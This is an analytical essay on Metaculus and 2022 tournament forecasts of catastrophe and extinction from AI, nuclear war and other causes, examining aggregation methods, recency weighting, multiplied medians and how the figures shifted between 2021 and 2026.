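If only one catastrophe can happen and it has only one cause, the probabilities that each cause is responsible, given a catastrophe, should add up to 100 percent. At one point after Besiroglu had completed the list, the Metaculus community predictions added up to 132 percent: 34 for AI, 30 for nuclear war, 27 for biotechnology, 21 for other risks, 11 for natural pandemics, 6 for climate change and 3 for nanotechnology.

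Part of the excess may be legitimate. Under Besiroglu's post, a commenter called MichaelA interpreted the questions as covering any catastrophe by 2100 rather than only the first, so more than one cause can be correct. In MichaelA's example, a nuclear war causes a catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pathogen causes another in 2060.

Repeated catastrophes probably cannot fully explain why the shares add up to 132 percent. If catastrophes strike independently and the chance of at least one by 2100 is 30 percent, the futures that contain any would contain 1.19 on average, so the shares could add up to 119 percent at most. They could reach 132 percent only if one catastrophe made others more likely, or if a single catastrophe counted under several causes. Besiroglu accepts that some catastrophes could make others worse, and a war that wrecked laboratories and hospitals might well do so. But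 inconsistent forecasts are at least as likely an explanation.

If each catastrophe can have only one principal cause and only the first catastrophe counts, the shares need scaling down. AI's share would fall from 34 percent to 26 percent, and the probabilities of AI catastrophe and near extinction would fall by about a quarter. The escalation probability would stay the same, because forecasters on the 95 percent question assume that an AI catastrophe has already happened.

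In May 2021 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, noticed that the listed risks added up to about 14 percent, roughly the headline probability he had seen, and asked whether this left any room for a catastrophe from an unlisted source. Each listed risk is a fraction of the headline probability, so Todd was in effect asking whether the fractions added up to 100 percent. ChristianM replied that the Metaculus prediction on the headline question was above 14 percent, which left some room. MichaelA later added that even an exact match would not rule out other causes, since the listed catastrophes could overlap.

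Todd also suggested a question about causes not on the list. Besiroglu opened one on 29 December 2021. It later had 33 forecasters, compared with 283 for the question on climate change.

### Different forecasters for each question

In reply to Todd, alexrjl advised against reading much into such comparisons, because different users forecast on each question and their answers can be fairly inconsistent. In late October 2025, Besiroglu's headline question had 413 forecasters, while the 95 percent question had 304 for AI, 194 for climate and 34 for other risks. At least 109 people who had forecast the chance of a catastrophe had therefore not forecast whether an AI catastrophe would escalate.

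People who worry about AI may be more likely to estimate how many people an AI catastrophe would kill than people who find the idea absurd, who have little reason to try. If so, the escalation probability reflects the views of people who take the danger fairly seriously. It isn't necessarily too high, because someone can think an AI catastrophe is likely and still expect most of humanity to survive it.

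Multiplying group figures causes trouble even when the same people answer everything. Suppose there are only two forecasters.

| | Any catastrophe | AI as the cause | Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | Near extinction through AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 80% | 90% | 28.8% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 25% | 45% | 50% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the three means gives 5.6 percent, well under half of the 14.5 percent that the two forecasters believe on average. The product is too low because A gives the higher answer to every question, and multiplying the means does not account for that pattern. If the people most worried about catastrophe tended to be the least worried about escalation, the product would be too high.

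Metaculus users disagree enough for this to matter. On the cause question, the community prediction was at one point 36.9 percent, with a displayed range of 15 to 75 percent. By June 2026, Metaculus showed 25 percent from 468 forecasters. Without each person's answers to all three questions, nobody can tell how far the published products are from the forecasters' own beliefs.

The scoring may also bias forecasts downward. Under Besiroglu's post, the commenter Linch quoted a half-joking Metaculus user who advised giving human extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody would be left to care about points. The same reasoning would favour low answers to the 95 percent question. Another commenter, Pablo, thought this incentive was negligible over such a long period. Pablo put the chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100 at 6 percent, the chance that a given user is alive at 1 percent,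 and the chance that such a user still cares at 15 percent. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about one in 10,000 that the points will matter to the person who earned them.

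## How the Metaculus figures for AI have moved

In October 2024 the community predictions on Besiroglu's three questions implied a 7.5 percent chance of near extinction through AI. By June 2026 they implied 2.6 percent, about the same as in early 2021. Most of the fall came from the question of whether an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would go on to cut the population by 95 percent or more. Forecasters put that chance at 68 percent in October 2024 and at only 22 percent by August 2025. They seem to have changed their minds about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, but a few dozen people could have produced the whole change.

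### The readings from 2021 to 2026

The number of forecasters follows each figure in brackets where Metaculus displayed it. The last column multiplies the three answers.

| Date | Headline question: population falls by 10 percent | Cause question: AI is the cause | 95 percent question | Near extinction through AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 24% | 22% | 51% | 2.7% |
| July 2023 | – | 41% (291) | – | – |
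| September 2024 | – | 35% (368) | 65% | – |
| October 2024 | 30% (347) | 37% | 68% (226) | 7.5% |
| Late December 2024 to mid-March 2025 | – | – | 45% (241) | – |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 35% (398) | – | 22% | – |
| 12 October 2025 | – | – | 26% (299) | – |
| Late October 2025 | 35% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (304) | 2.8% |
| June 2026 | – | 25% (468) | 30% (329) | 2.6% |

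All of these figures are community predictions. The 2022 and 2023 tables in Besiroglu's post use the Metaculus prediction, so they don't belong in this series.

Metaculus shows recent news stories beside many of its questions, which helps to date the readings. The September 2024 figures appeared next to stories about OpenAI's o1 model, and the October figures next to stories from the 9th and 10th of that month. Metaculus also lists the latest forecasts on related questions. The 26 percent for 12 October 2025 appeared in such a list beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), and the 27 percent for AI's share of catastrophes beside lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). The June 2026 product uses the headline figure from late October 2025.

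The early 2025 row comes from *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reviews forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The post multiplies 33 percent by 40 percent to get a 13.2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Multiplying that by the 50 percent chance of escalation gives 6.6 percent. The 45 percent figure, which Metaculus displayed at some point that winter, may be slightly older or newer than the 50 percent one.

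### The rise up to 2024

The implied chance of near extinction from AI nearly tripled between early 2021 and October 2024. The answer to the cause question, AI's share of catastrophes, rose the most, by a factor of 1.7. The other two answers each rose by a factor of 1.3.

David Mandel's *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023) covers part of this rise. It reports that AI's share stayed between 20 and 30 percent from September 2019 to September 2022, and then between 30 and 50 percent until July 2023. On 20 July 2023, AI stood at 41 percent, nuclear war at 33, biotechnology at 27, climate change at 5 and nanotechnology at 3. The curve for nuclear war had been much flatter than the one for AI, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had put nuclear weapons back in the news. General pessimism would have raised the figures for the other causes as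 well, so something specific to AI seems to have moved the forecasters.

Mandel explains this by saying that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made many more people aware of superintelligence and of the difficulty of keeping it aligned with human goals. Several other Metaculus forecasts moved in the same direction after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The chance that a machine would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60 to 92 percent by July 2023. The chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem before the first weak form of general AI fell from 10 to 5 percent. The expected date of an AI catastrophe, assuming one happens this century, moved from July 2050 to August 2038.

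The timing fits the cause question less well. According to Mandel, AI's share rose above its old range around September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may have pushed the share higher or kept it up, but it can't have started the rise.

Mandel cautions that these numbers describe how people perceive the risk and do not estimate the risk itself. The group of forecasters also changed over time, so the numbers don't track the same people's views. The question about the date of an AI catastrophe had 93 forecasters in November 2022 and 121 in July 2023, and the way Metaculus weights forecasts gives the 28 newcomers disproportionate influence.

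### Which answer drove the fall

From October 2024 to June 2026, the product fell by a factor of 2.9. If only the forecast on the 95 percent question had changed, the product would have fallen from 7.5 to 3.3 percent. If only the forecast on the cause question had changed, it would have fallen to 5.1 percent. The forecast on the headline question rose from 30 to 35 percent, which alone would have raised the product to 8.8 percent.

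This comparison depends on the starting date. In early 2025, AI's share was at 40 percent and the chance of escalation had already fallen to 50 percent. Measured from then, the two AI questions contributed about equally to the fall. But the cause question was also unsteady that winter. On or before 25 March 2025, Metaculus showed it at 30 percent, from 384 forecasters, with the middle half of answers between 10 and 66.6 percent. Starting from 30 percent instead of 40 would again attribute most of the fall to the 95 percent question.

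The implied probability of an AI catastrophe fell from 11.1 percent in October 2024 to 8.8 percent in June 2026, a much smaller drop than for near extinction. The implied probability of a catastrophe from other causes rose from 19 to 26 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that forecasters in 2026 thought the loss of a tenth of humanity was more likely than before and the loss of nearly everyone less likely.

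The 2026 product is back near its early 2021 level, but the two probabilities multiplied to get it have changed a lot. In early 2021 the implied chance of an AI catastrophe was lower, at 5.3 percent, and the chance of escalation was much higher, at 51 percent.

### Changes to the site

The first drop on the 95 percent question, from 68 percent to 45 or 50, came within a few months of a complete rebuild of the Metaculus website. Sylvain (2024) announced the rebuild on 7 October 2024 in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*. A new method of combining forecasts could lower a figure even if no forecaster changed their answer.

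The evidence is mostly against this explanation. The 68 percent reading dates from about three days after the announcement, so the launch itself did not lower the figure. Shortly before the launch, Metaculus published a guide for programmers, christian's *Updates to Metaculus API*, which lists dozens of changes to the format of the site's data. The community prediction is named "recency_weighted" in the new format, but the old format already had a recency-weighted version, and the guide mentions no new formula.

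A new formula would also have affected the other two questions. The headline figure was 30 percent in both early and late October 2024. By early 2025 it had risen to 33 percent, while AI's share had gone from 37 to 40 percent in the review on LessWrong. It would be a strange coincidence if a reweighting had lowered only one of the three, though it could have done so by, for example, giving less weight to a group with unusual views about escalation.

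Expiring forecasts are another possible cause. *The State of Metaculus*, a review of 2024, says that forecasters can now withdraw their forecasts. Metaculus can automatically withdraw a forecast that its owner hasn't confirmed for a long time. Metaculus' *News* page lists a notice called "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal" on 18 June 2025. That date falls after the readings of 45 to 50 percent and before the low of 22 percent.

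The expiry rule probably doesn't explain the change, although the dates fit. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, a forecast lapses by default after 10 percent of the question's lifetime. The 95 percent question runs from January 2019 to December 2099, so its forecasts last about eight years. Even a forecast from the opening day would stay in place until early 2027, unless its owner had chosen a shorter period. The default might have been stricter in June 2025, but only old forecasts would have lapsed, and Metaculus gives those almost no weight.

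The FAQ also rules out AI forecasting bots as an explanation for the change in 2025, when Metaculus was running tournaments for them, because bots do not count towards the community prediction by default.

Recent figures are harder to check because in November 2024 Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus prediction, which weighted forecasters by their track record. Readers can no longer see whether the better forecasters changed their forecasts along with the rest. The loss is small for ordinary questions, since the Metaculus prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. It is greater for the Ragnarök questions, where the two aggregates differed noticeably in 2021.

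### How few people can move the figure

The community prediction is a median in which recent forecasts count for more. Metaculus keeps the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from the oldest, n = 1, to the newest, n = N. Each forecast then has a weight proportional to

e^√n.

On a question with 226 forecasts, the newest has more than a million times the weight of the oldest. According to the FAQ, roughly √N people need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially on a question with N forecasters. For the 95 percent question, √N was 15 in October 2024, and 15 more people had forecast by the next reading.

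With the formula, we can calculate how much of each later reading could come from people who joined after October 2024. The last column assumes that none of the 226 earlier forecasters updated or withdrew a forecast. If some updated, the newcomers' share would be smaller.

| Reading of the 95 percent question | Forecasters | Joined since October 2024 | Newcomers' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
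| 45%, winter 2024–25 | 241 | 15 | 41% |
| 26%, 12 October 2025 | 299 | 73 | 91% |
| 30%, late October 2025 | 304 | 78 | 92% |
| 30%, June 2026 | 329 | 103 | 96% |

In June 2026, the most recent 23 or so of the 329 forecasts made up half the total weight. The 68 percent of 2024 and the 30 percent of 2026 could therefore come from almost entirely different people.

The formula also shows why expired forecasts can't explain much. Of the 241 forecasts in the winter reading, the oldest 100 together had about 0.25 percent of the weight. Deleting them would mainly affect the result by making Metaculus renumber the rest, which would raise the newest 15 forecasts' share of the weight from 41 to 51 percent.

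Recency weighting applies to all three questions, but only one of them fell by more than half. The 95 percent question is especially sensitive because its forecasters disagree so much. In the winter reading, a quarter of the weighted answers were at or below 13 percent and another quarter were at or above 86 percent. When answers split into a low group and a high group, the median falls between them, where there are few answers, and a small change in the size of either group can move it a lot.

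| | Answers in order (percent) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 10, 10, 15, 70, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 70 | 51 |
| After one person moves from 70 to 12 | 5, 10, 10, 12, 15, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 15 | 44 |

The median falls by 55 points and the mean by about 6, although eight of the nine people haven't moved.

The real distribution is unlikely to be so extreme. But even if the answers between the median and the upper quartile were evenly spread, five people could account for the whole difference from October. In the winter reading, the five newest forecasts had about 16 percent of the weight. If all five were low, replacing them with very high ones would have raised the community prediction from 45 percent to about 70. The same switch on the headline question in August 2025, when Besiroglu's question page gave a range of 10 to 60 percent, would have moved the figure by about 12 points.

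The mean would be steadier than the median. In autumn 2024 the mean answers were 36.1 percent on the headline question, 40.2 percent on the cause question and 60 percent on the 95 percent question. Their product is 8.7 percent, fairly close to the 7.5 percent from the medians. Means for 2025 and 2026 would show how much of the later fall comes from the median crossing the gap.

The same caution applies to the rise that Mandel describes. Between November 2022 and July 2023, 28 people joined the question about the date of an AI catastrophe, and under this formula they would have had up to 78 percent of the weight. The twelve-year shift in the expected date could have come almost entirely from people who hadn't forecast before ChatGPT. In that case, ChatGPT would still have caused the shift, but by attracting new forecasters to the question rather than by changing anyone's opinion.

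### Whether forecasters changed their minds

Five people could have caused the 23-point drop on the 95 percent question, so it doesn't need an important event to explain it. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that readers can learn from such forecasts even if the levels are unreliable, because a significant change in a prediction implies that something important has happened. That inference is too strong for this question.

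Noise alone is a poor explanation for the whole period. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of how community predictions change over time, found that predictions on questions with few forecasts tend to be noisy and to drift back after a move. The 95 percent question recovered slightly, from 22 percent in August 2025 to 30 percent in late October, but it was still at 30 percent in June 2026. By then another 25 people had forecast, and they made up about half of the weight. If these newcomers had been split in the same way as the forecasters of October 2024, the figure would probably have climbed back towards 60 or 70 percent.

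This evidence would be stronger if the newcomers had answered without seeing the community prediction. Metaculus hides it only for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't bias later ones. On a question from 2019, everyone can see it unless they turn it off. Someone without a firm view may enter a number close to it, so a prediction that fell by chance could stay low.

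The cause question gives clearer evidence of a real shift. It has many more forecasters, and its Metaculus page showed 25 percent in June 2026, the lowest of the readings since 2023. Metaculus users also lowered their forecast that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of general AI, from 7 percent in early 2025 to 2 percent by October 2025. A handful of random answers would not easily explain a fall on all three AI risk questions, although the same few people may have forecast on all of them.

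One possible reason is that forecasters came to expect general AI later. The LessWrong review found that forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold gave general AI around an even chance or better of arriving before 2030. In June 2026 the median date on Metaculus' question about the first general AI system was February 2033. The review also reports that in early 2025 Metaculus users put the existential risk from general AI at 50 percent if it arrived between 2025 and 2030, and at 29 percent if it arrived in the 2030s. By those figures, such a delay would lower the risk considerably.

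However, the expected date of an AI catastrophe hardly changed. In early 2025 the median had been between 2035 and 2037 for over a year, and in October 2025 it was April 2036. According to the review, this may be partly because there were few new forecasts. The question had 164 forecasters by October 2025, only 43 more than in July 2023. Forecasters may also have started to picture AI catastrophes that would leave more survivors, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

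These figures do not show that any individual became less worried. People who joined in 2025 may have been calmer about AI from the start, while the pessimists of 2024 kept their forecasts but counted for less in the aggregate. Metaculus could check whether forecasters changed their minds or the sample changed by taking the people who answered the 95 percent question in 2024 and updated in 2026, and comparing their answers from the two years.

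## Why Metaculus gives a much lower figure for extinction itself

In October 2025 Metaculus users gave human extinction before 2100 a chance of 1 percent. Their answers to two other questions that month implied a chance of about 3.5 percent that a catastrophe would cut the population by at least 95 percent. Both figures can be right, because such a fall would leave around 400 million people alive, and forecasters think a population of that size would probably survive. Other versions of the comparison show a gap of up to fortyfold. The chance of survival explains only part of that gap, and much of the rest probably comes from multiplying median forecasts.

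### The extinction question

The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. *Fixed typos* (Sempere, 2021), an update to a collection of published risk estimates, reproduces the question's rules. The answer is Yes if no humans are living on Earth on 1 January 2100. To count as human, a creature must descend through live births from people alive around 2000, or be able to have children with them. Uploaded minds and engineered species do not count, so the answer could be Yes even if humanity had peacefully replaced itself with them.

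The background text also quotes the 19 percent median from the 2008 Oxford survey, with a warning that such a conference attracts worried people.

| Date | Median | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1% | mean 8% |
| Early 2021 | 1% | mean 7% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 1% | 1,285 forecasters, middle half of answers from 0.1 to 8% |
| 13 July 2025 | 0.3% | – |
| 25 July 2025 | 0.5% | – |
| Late October 2025 | 1% | about 1,800 forecasters |

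The early medians may be too high. In 2020 Metaculus did not accept answers below 1 percent, so a median of 1 percent meant that at least half of the weighted answers were at that minimum. By the winter of 2024–25 Metaculus displayed answers as low as 0.1 percent, but the median was still 1 percent.

### Dickens's comparison

In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, the blogger Michael Dickens (2025) wanted a forecast of existential risk to adopt as a default view, but found that the Metaculus figures seemed to contradict one another. The chance of extinction before 2100 stood at 0.3 percent, while the Ragnarök series implied that the chance of a 95 percent fall in population was 12.16 percent according to the community prediction, or 3.66 percent according to the Metaculus prediction.

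All three figures cover every cause. The 3.66 percent is exactly the sum of the near-extinction column in Besiroglu's September 2023 table, so it was almost two years old when Dickens compared it with the extinction forecast. Dickens doesn't show how the 12.16 percent was calculated, but it is probably the same sum using community predictions. A rough version of that sum for autumn 2024 comes to 10 percent, about three quarters of it from AI.

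Twelve days later a commenter called skmmcj recalculated the figure in fewer steps. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred from any cause, would reduce the population by 95 percent or more at 10 percent. Multiplying this by the 35 percent chance of a catastrophe gives 3.5 percent for near extinction. By then the forecast for extinction had risen to 0.5 percent. Skmmcj pointed out that the two figures are consistent if the remaining 5 percent of humanity would have a 14 percent chance of dying out too.

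Third, Dickens compared the 0.3 percent forecast for extinction with a question about the existential risk from general AI. The answers ranged from 9.3 to 50 percent, depending on when such AI arrives, and Dickens considered them incompatible with the extinction forecast. The conflict is less clear here, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive.

### What happens to 400 million survivors

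Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) covers the step that skmmcj had to infer. It is conditional on the population falling below 400 million by 2100, which is almost the same threshold as a 95 percent fall.

In December 2024 Metaculus showed a 30 percent chance of extinction from such a position, based on 36 forecasters, with the middle half of their answers between 6.5 and 60 percent. The figure was 29 percent in early October 2025 and 22 percent later that month, both times with 44 forecasters. Since the newest of 44 forecasts carries about 8.5 percent of the total weight, two people revising their answers could have caused the whole drop.

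Multiplying each estimate of near extinction by these probabilities gives an estimate of extinction.

| Estimate of near extinction, all causes | Figure | Extinction, if 30% of remnants die out | Extinction, if 22% die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, community prediction | 12.16% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Dickens, Metaculus prediction | 3.66% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Skmmcj | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The last two rows closely match the 1 percent forecast on the extinction question in October 2025. They are about twice the 0.5 percent that skmmcj saw and three times the 0.3 percent that Dickens saw, but the extinction forecast more than tripled between July and October. The first row is still roughly 3 to 12 times too high.

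Different deadlines could explain a little more of the gap. The extinction question requires the last person to be dead by 2100, while the Ragnarök questions allow an extra 25 years, so a catastrophe in the 2090s could count for the Ragnarök questions but not for the extinction question. This probably matters little for AI. On a related question listed beside jzima's, forecasters who assumed that AI would cause extinction before 2300 gave a median date of February 2046 for the last death, and only about a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2086.

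Forecasters are fairly optimistic about any survivors who get through the first 20 years. One Metaculus question shows a 75 percent chance that humanity would grow back to 5 billion by the year 3000. On a related question, *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million, how many* (2020), the median forecast is that regaining even one billion would take 1,300 years. These answers come from only 28 and 56 people, but they fit the view that a 95 percent fall in population and extinction are very different outcomes.

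They may fit nuclear wars and pandemics, where nothing deliberately pursues the survivors, better than AI. In Besiroglu's 2023 table, however, AI accounts for 93 percent of the near-extinction risk. A forecaster who agreed with that table would have to answer the 400-million question mainly with AI in mind. An answer of 22 percent would then imply that an AI that had already killed 95 percent of people would usually fail to kill the rest, or stop trying to. Forecasters may believe that, or they may have been thinking of a more familiar disaster.

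### Scores that nobody will collect

The extinction question includes a request to forecast in good faith, even though points will be worth little if humanity dies out. In the comments on Tamay Besiroglu's post, Linch suspected that some users were following the half-joking advice to enter the lowest possible probability, or were careless about these questions for other reasons. Linch urged readers to rely more on other sources. But Linch added that Metaculus's mistakes are easy to spot because it publishes its numbers, while other sources may make larger mistakes that nobody can see.

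Pablo Stafforini replied that the points have only about a one in 10,000 chance of ever mattering to the user, which leaves almost no reason to cheat. Linch thought users were somewhat more likely to be alive in 2100 than Stafforini estimated, but even if they were ten times more likely, the points would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of mattering.

Forecasters also gain little by understating the risk. Someone who believes it is 3 percent but enters 0.1 percent improves their Brier score by less than 0.001 if humanity survives, and any concern for honesty should outweigh that. Stafforini was more worried about questions with nearer deadlines, where users can expect to receive their points, and hesitated to discuss the tactic publicly in case more people adopted it.

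People don't always respond to incentives in proportion to their size, and some may enjoy gaming a question for its own sake. The spread of answers gives a rough limit on how much insincere forecasts could have lowered the median. In the winter of 2024–25, the lowest quarter of the weighted answers were at or below 0.1 percent. Deleting them all would raise the median from 1 percent to perhaps 3 or 4 percent. Assuming that all of them were insincere is extreme, because anyone who sincerely thinks extinction is almost impossible would also enter 0.1 percent.

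The incentive to forecast low is nearly as strong on the questions about a 95 percent fall in population. A forecaster would have about a one in twenty chance of surviving such a fall, and survivors would care little about their Metaculus scores. If the incentive lowers both forecasts by a similar factor, the ratio between them stays the same. The incentive could widen the gap only if users gamed the extinction question more often, which is possible because that question is far better known.

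The lack of any useful reward may do more harm than the temptation to cheat. Dickens quotes Linch's reasons for distrust, including that one of Linch's own comments had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10 percent. Forecasts that move so easily are noisy, but noise could raise or lower them.

### Different people and multiplied medians

By late October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast on the extinction question and 413 on the question about a 10 percent fall in population. Only 43 had answered skmmcj's general question about a 95 percent fall, so at most 2.4 percent of the extinction forecasters could have answered it too. Metaculus does not require the forecasts on different questions to be consistent.

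The forecasts of a 95 percent fall in population are inconsistent with one another. On the general question, forecasters give a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe would cut the population that far. Multiplying each cause's share of catastrophes by its own escalation probability and adding the results gives 13 to 17 percent, depending on whether the shares are first scaled down to add up to 100 percent. This calculation uses the October 2025 escalation probabilities of 30 percent for AI, 7 percent for biological catastrophes and 23.9 percent for "other risks", and older figures where no recent ones exist. Near extinction would then have a probability of about 5 or 6 percent rather than 3.5 percent.

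The people who chose the extinction question may be less worried than those who chose the Ragnarök questions, but a shortage of people interested in AI can't explain the low figures. Medians were also very low among forecasters who had sought out questions about AI killing everyone. In January 2025, 44 people had answered the question by lbiii about whether AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100, and their median was 1 percent. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* also had a median of 1 percent, from 70 people in October 2024.

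The means are much higher than the medians. On lbiii's question the mean was 19.1 percent. If half the answers were at or below 1 percent, the other half must have averaged about 37 percent or more. On the question about the five years after general AI, the mean was 13.2 percent. In both cases the median barely reflects the large minority who expected disaster.

The Ragnarök calculation treats such disagreement differently, because it takes a median at every step before multiplying. Suppose three people answer both questions.

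| | Catastrophe | Near extinction given catastrophe | Near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 40% | 50% | 1% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 20 percent, although two of the three people put near extinction at 1 percent or less. A doubts that a catastrophe will happen, and B doubts that it would kill nearly everyone. Each question has only one sceptic, so its median comes from one of the other two people. If Metaculus asked the same three people about near extinction in a single question, the median would be 1 percent.

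More steps create more chances for this to happen. Dickens's community figure probably rests on three questions for each cause and skmmcj's on only two, which may be one reason skmmcj's is lower. The effect isn't guaranteed, since multiplying medians can also give too low a result when the pessimists at each step are different people. But the means suggest that it matters here. For AI, the mean answers to the three Ragnarök questions in autumn 2024 multiply to 8.7 percent for near extinction, while the mean for fewer than 5,000 survivors was 19.1 percent a few months later. With means, the gap reverses, and the worse outcome appears more than twice as likely, which no one person could consistently believe.

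### How much remains unexplained

The 2025 figures that cover all causes need almost no explanation. Forecasters who expect 22 to 30 percent of remnants to die out should put extinction at about 1 percent, and in October they did. But the 12.16 percent figure, even after allowing for survivors, is 3 to 12 times the extinction forecast. Without each person's answers to all the questions, nobody can tell how much of that remaining gap comes from multiplying medians, from having different forecasters, or from changes of opinion.

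For AI alone, even the size of the gap is uncertain. In early 2025 the Ragnarök questions implied a 6.6 percent chance of near extinction through AI, and lbiii's question put the chance of fewer than 5,000 survivors at 1 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first implies a 15 percent chance that an AI disaster that had killed 95 percent of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. By late October the Ragnarök figure had fallen to 2.8 percent and the forecast on lbiii's question, with 76 forecasters, had risen to 2 percent, so the implied chance was about 70 percent.

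The Metaculus forecast of extinction within five years of general AI has also fluctuated. It rose from 1 percent in October 2024 to 7 percent in early 2025, and by July 2026 it was 1 percent again, based on 168 forecasters. Because the forecast had been 1 percent before it rose, its fall during 2025 is weaker evidence of growing optimism than it seems when the series starts at 7 percent.

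## The 2022 tournament on catastrophe and extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, unlike on Metaculus, the same people forecast both catastrophe and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. They were not asked how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction, so the probabilities below are implied by their median forecasts through 2100. For an AI catastrophe, the implied chance of extinction is 18 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. For nuclear war, it is about 2 percent among superforecasters.

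### Participants, stages and payments

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post says 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but this must be a mistake, because it also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, one of the organisers, who calls the experts a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that worries a good deal about extinction.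 The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than their peers. Three others whom Karger invited declined because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong.

In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers merged these teams in the third stage, and each team reviewed the other teams' forecasts in the fourth. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and their written explanations totalled more than five million words. Teammates' votes on the most useful comments decided who received the prizes.

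The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For later dates, participants gave their own forecast and predicted both what the superforecasters would say and what the experts would say. They could earn money only for these two predictions, through reciprocal scoring. The published medians for 2050 and 2100 come from participants' own forecasts. Hadshar calls the forecasts incentivised, but for these dates the incentive was only indirect.

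Over four months of discussion, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction through AI by 2100 fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' median fell from 6 to 3 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither group materially changed the other's views.

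Part of the fall in the experts' forecasts could be due to dropout, since 51 percent of the experts left, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Karger thinks dropout had little effect on the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. A commenter under the announcement worried that the experts who took part may be unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction through AI, because spending months on a forecasting tournament is a much odder choice for a scientist than for a superforecaster.

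### Forecasts for AI and nuclear war

The table shows the medians Hadshar reports. The same 88 superforecasters answered both AI questions. Thirty AI experts answered the catastrophe question, and 29 answered the extinction question.

| Group and cause | Deadline | Catastrophe | Extinction (under 5,000 people) | Implied escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
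| | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 2030 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| | 2050 | 1.83% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| | 2100 | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to be divided among the risks. But in the survey held after the tournament, they gave nuclear war the largest share of $50 billion in an imaginary world that had spent nothing on the risks so far. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as the more neglected risk but would still spend more on nuclear war overall.

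The organisers' funders feared that public discussion of pathogens could give people dangerous ideas, so participants answered the pathogen questions only in the later survey. The superforecasters' medians imply that a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen would have about a 1 percent chance of ending in extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.2 percent for a natural pathogen. For asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control, the figure is 9 percent, well above that for nuclear war, though the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from these causes are both tiny.

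Across all causes, the superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 9 percent and of extinction at 1 percent, which implies an 11 percent chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The medians for all the experts, including those who do not work on AI, were 20 and 6 percent, which implies a 30 percent chance.

### Why escalation rises with the deadline

The superforecasters' implied escalation probability for AI is 18 times higher for 2100 than for 2030. One explanation is that they expected AI to become more capable. A catastrophe in the 2020s would have to come from a fairly weak system, perhaps one that helped a terrorist make a pathogen or led a government to launch nuclear weapons by mistake. The superforecasters thought neither pathogens nor nuclear weapons were likely to kill everyone, but a later AI system might be able to.

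Dividing the increase in the median probability of extinction from one date to the next by the increase for catastrophe gives a rough escalation probability for that period. Between 2050 and 2100, for example, the superforecasters' median rises by 0.35 percentage points for extinction and 1.4 points for catastrophe, which gives an escalation probability of 25 percent.

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
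|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 1% | 6% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 4% | 23% |
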